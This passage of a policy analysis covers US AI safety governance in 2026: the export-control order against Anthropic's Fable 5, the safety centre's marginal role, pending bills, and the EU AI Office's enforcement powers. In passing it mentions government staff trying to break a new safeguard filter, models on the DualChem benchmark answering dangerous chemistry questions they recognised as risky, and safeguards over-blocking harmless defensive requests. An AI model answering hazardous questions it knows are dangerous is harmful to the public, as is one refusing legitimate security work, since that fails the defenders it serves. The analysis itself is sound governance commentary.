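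Journalists' accounts of how officials made the decision rely largely on unnamed sources. Transformer describes a struggle among people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the former AI adviser David Sacks, with Lutnick apparently less influential. Fall was briefed on what the model could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before the order. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence. Consistent with this, neither Anthropic's statement nor Lutnick's public comments mention a test result as the reason for the order.

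The centre had more to do with ending the controls. On the Monday after the order, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique 99.9 percent of the time, and the centre's staff tried to break it. 9to5Google reports that they called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

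This looks like a small but direct use of the centre's advice. Bessent and Wiles were already pressing the Commerce Department to restore access. Lutnick also attached conditions that went beyond the filter, according to a letter described by DW. The test probably made the model easier to approve and may have hastened the decision, but the department would very likely have found a way to lift the controls without it.

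### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

In late June, within two weeks of the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so at the government's request. The government later allowed a general release. According to Transformer, the centre again played only a peripheral role.

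The administration issued no formal order this time. But the government had just shut down an OpenAI competitor's newest models in an afternoon, so the company had a strong reason to treat the request as more than advice. An adviser without legal powers can sometimes rely in this way on the power of another part of government. In this case the White House and the Commerce Department's leaders used that power, and the centre did not direct them.

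Nobody in government or industry is legally obliged to listen to the US centre, and Transformer blames the centre's weakness on this. But the same is true of the UK institute, so it cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos each list several weaknesses found by the British testers and none found by the Americans. The UK institute's larger budget and staff explain part of this difference, and some of the US centre's findings may have stayed confidential. The British testers also had steadier leadership and permission to publish, both of which a government can give an advisory body without passing a law.

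The comparison is a little unfair to the Americans, because British ministers have never had to decide whether to shut down a leading model made by a British company. If they did, the people closest to the prime minister might well push the testers aside too.

### From Fall's resignation to the Super Intelligence Force

Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed. The Commerce Department gave no reason. It made Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also the acting head of the centre, according to a statement to CyberScoop. Around that time the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The White House did not name the centre among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, even though cybersecurity is first on the centre's list of risks. In August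 members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing.

On 29 September Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI, and the centre soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House also presented a voluntary accord with AI companies that day (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November his administration had not said how it would check whether they kept their promises.

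In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

The centre still produced some technical work. Later that month Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, the first result of a research agreement it had announced with the centre in February 2025. The test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either useful or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tried it on about 30 leading models. A typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. Many recognised that a question might be dangerous and answered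 it anyway.

The government chose chemistry as the subject of DualChem, so an official client wanted this research. Scale also published it, which the centre could not easily have done with its own findings at the time. But Scale sells testing to governments and hopes to build more tests like this one. Nobody has yet linked DualChem to a decision about a particular model.

In November the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously. Critics fear the White House will soften or bury findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

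The UK institute's access to the prime minister partly supports the second view, but the institute also kept publishing its results. If a centre reports privately to the White House and publishes little, it could have a lot of influence or none, and outsiders would not know which.

### What the bills would change

Burns's removal and the export controls made members of Congress more interested in the centre. They have proposed two kinds of bill. One would give the centre a legal basis but leave it an adviser, and the other would create a regulator.

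The AI Security and Innovation Act belongs to the first kind. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who also supports reviving a congressional technology office, sponsored it, and the House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An earlier draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million. Committee rules limited the newer bill to $20 million. The bill would only permit this spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

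The three main proposals for a regulator are stronger. All would put it in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to a later Transformer article, *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None would override stricter state laws. The proposals differ in what else they would require:

| Proposal | Kind | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
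| AI Security and Innovation Act | Legal basis for the centre | Up to $20 million a year; a study of moving the centre out of NIST and giving it more authority |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Regulator | Government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Regulator | Approval needed before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Regulator | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

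None of the three proposals was law in early December. The SAFE AI draft had one Republican supporter, and the others had none. Any proposal that Congress has not passed by January will lapse, as will the bill for a new technology office if it has not passed by then.

Obernolte's bill would probably have changed little about the events of 2026. A legal basis makes it harder for a future secretary to close the centre, and could help it recruit people who want job security. But the White House could still have objected to Burns, and the export control bureau could still have acted on Amazon's report. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by defunding it, even though that office had a founding statute. A duty to publish assessments, with exceptions for dangerous details, would address what happened in June more directly.

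The regulators' bills would deal with another weakness, which is that developers can refuse to take part. Under the SAFE AI draft, evaluators working inside a company could also see a model months before its launch, when there would be time to change it. But most of that draft's provisions would not take effect for 18 months, a long time given how quickly models improved in the UK institute's hacking tests.

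Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, State or War. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, so moving a regulator out of it would reduce one conflict of interest, but it would not have kept the White House out of a decision as large as the one on Fable 5.

### The powers of the EU AI Office

The European Union already has the kind of regulator these bills describe. The AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The heaviest duties apply to models that may pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

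The Commission enforces these duties through the AI Office. The Act gives it four main powers:

1. It can demand documents and other information from a provider.
2. If that information is not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access, which may include source code.
3. It can request that a provider comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
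4. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

The Act also connects an advisory body to these powers. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and the office may then use its powers to investigate. The office can ignore the panel, just as the other advisers in this history could be ignored, but the people who read the panel's alerts can act on them the same day.

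The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them began a year later. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. During the first year, the office helped companies follow a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

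By early December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months and did not appear to have fined anyone under them. Fines take time because the Commission must first send a company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was against X in December 2025, almost two years after it opened the case. The Commission may already have used its power to demand information from AI companies, which it can do without a public announcement.

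### What legal powers have added, and what they have cost

Europe's main gain so far is that companies cannot opt out. Meta declined to sign the code but must still obey the Act, whereas a company that declines to work with the UK institute or the American centre has no obligation to them. The threat of a fine may also have encouraged other companies to sign the code, although those that already published safety policies gave up little. Nobody has yet shown that the AI Office has made a model safer, but developers have fixed particular flaws after tests by the UK institute, which has no powers.

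Legal power let the US government act quickly. The Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours, which no advisory institute has ever done. It used a law written for a different purpose, gave few reasons and kept the models off the market for 19 days over a technique that other models apparently made unnecessary. Christopher Padilla, who ran export policy under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed the danger of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The safeguards that ended the dispute also blocked harmless requests more often, which made Fable 5 less useful to people who defend computer networks.

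In June, just after the government had shut down its product, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A company in that position would probably prefer predictable rules to sudden orders, but Anthropic could have opposed any blocking power at all. The European procedure is closer to what Anthropic asked for, though it would be slow in an emergency, and a provider can challenge a fine in court.

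Legal power does not give a regulator expertise. The AI Office can demand a model's source code, but it then needs people who can test the model as well as its makers can. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing models' dangerous abilities. The American case is worse in one respect, because the government already employed good testers but made its largest decision of the year mostly without them.

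It is harder to judge whether legal powers make companies less cooperative or candid. The European code offers some reassurance, because most of the leading American developers signed it while continuing to work with the UK institute. But signing a code is much easier than admitting a flaw. When OpenAI gave the British testers GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, it knew that they could not stop the release. The AI Office could fine a company 3 percent of its turnover, and whether companies would give it the same access will be clearer once it has evaluated a model against the developer's wishes.
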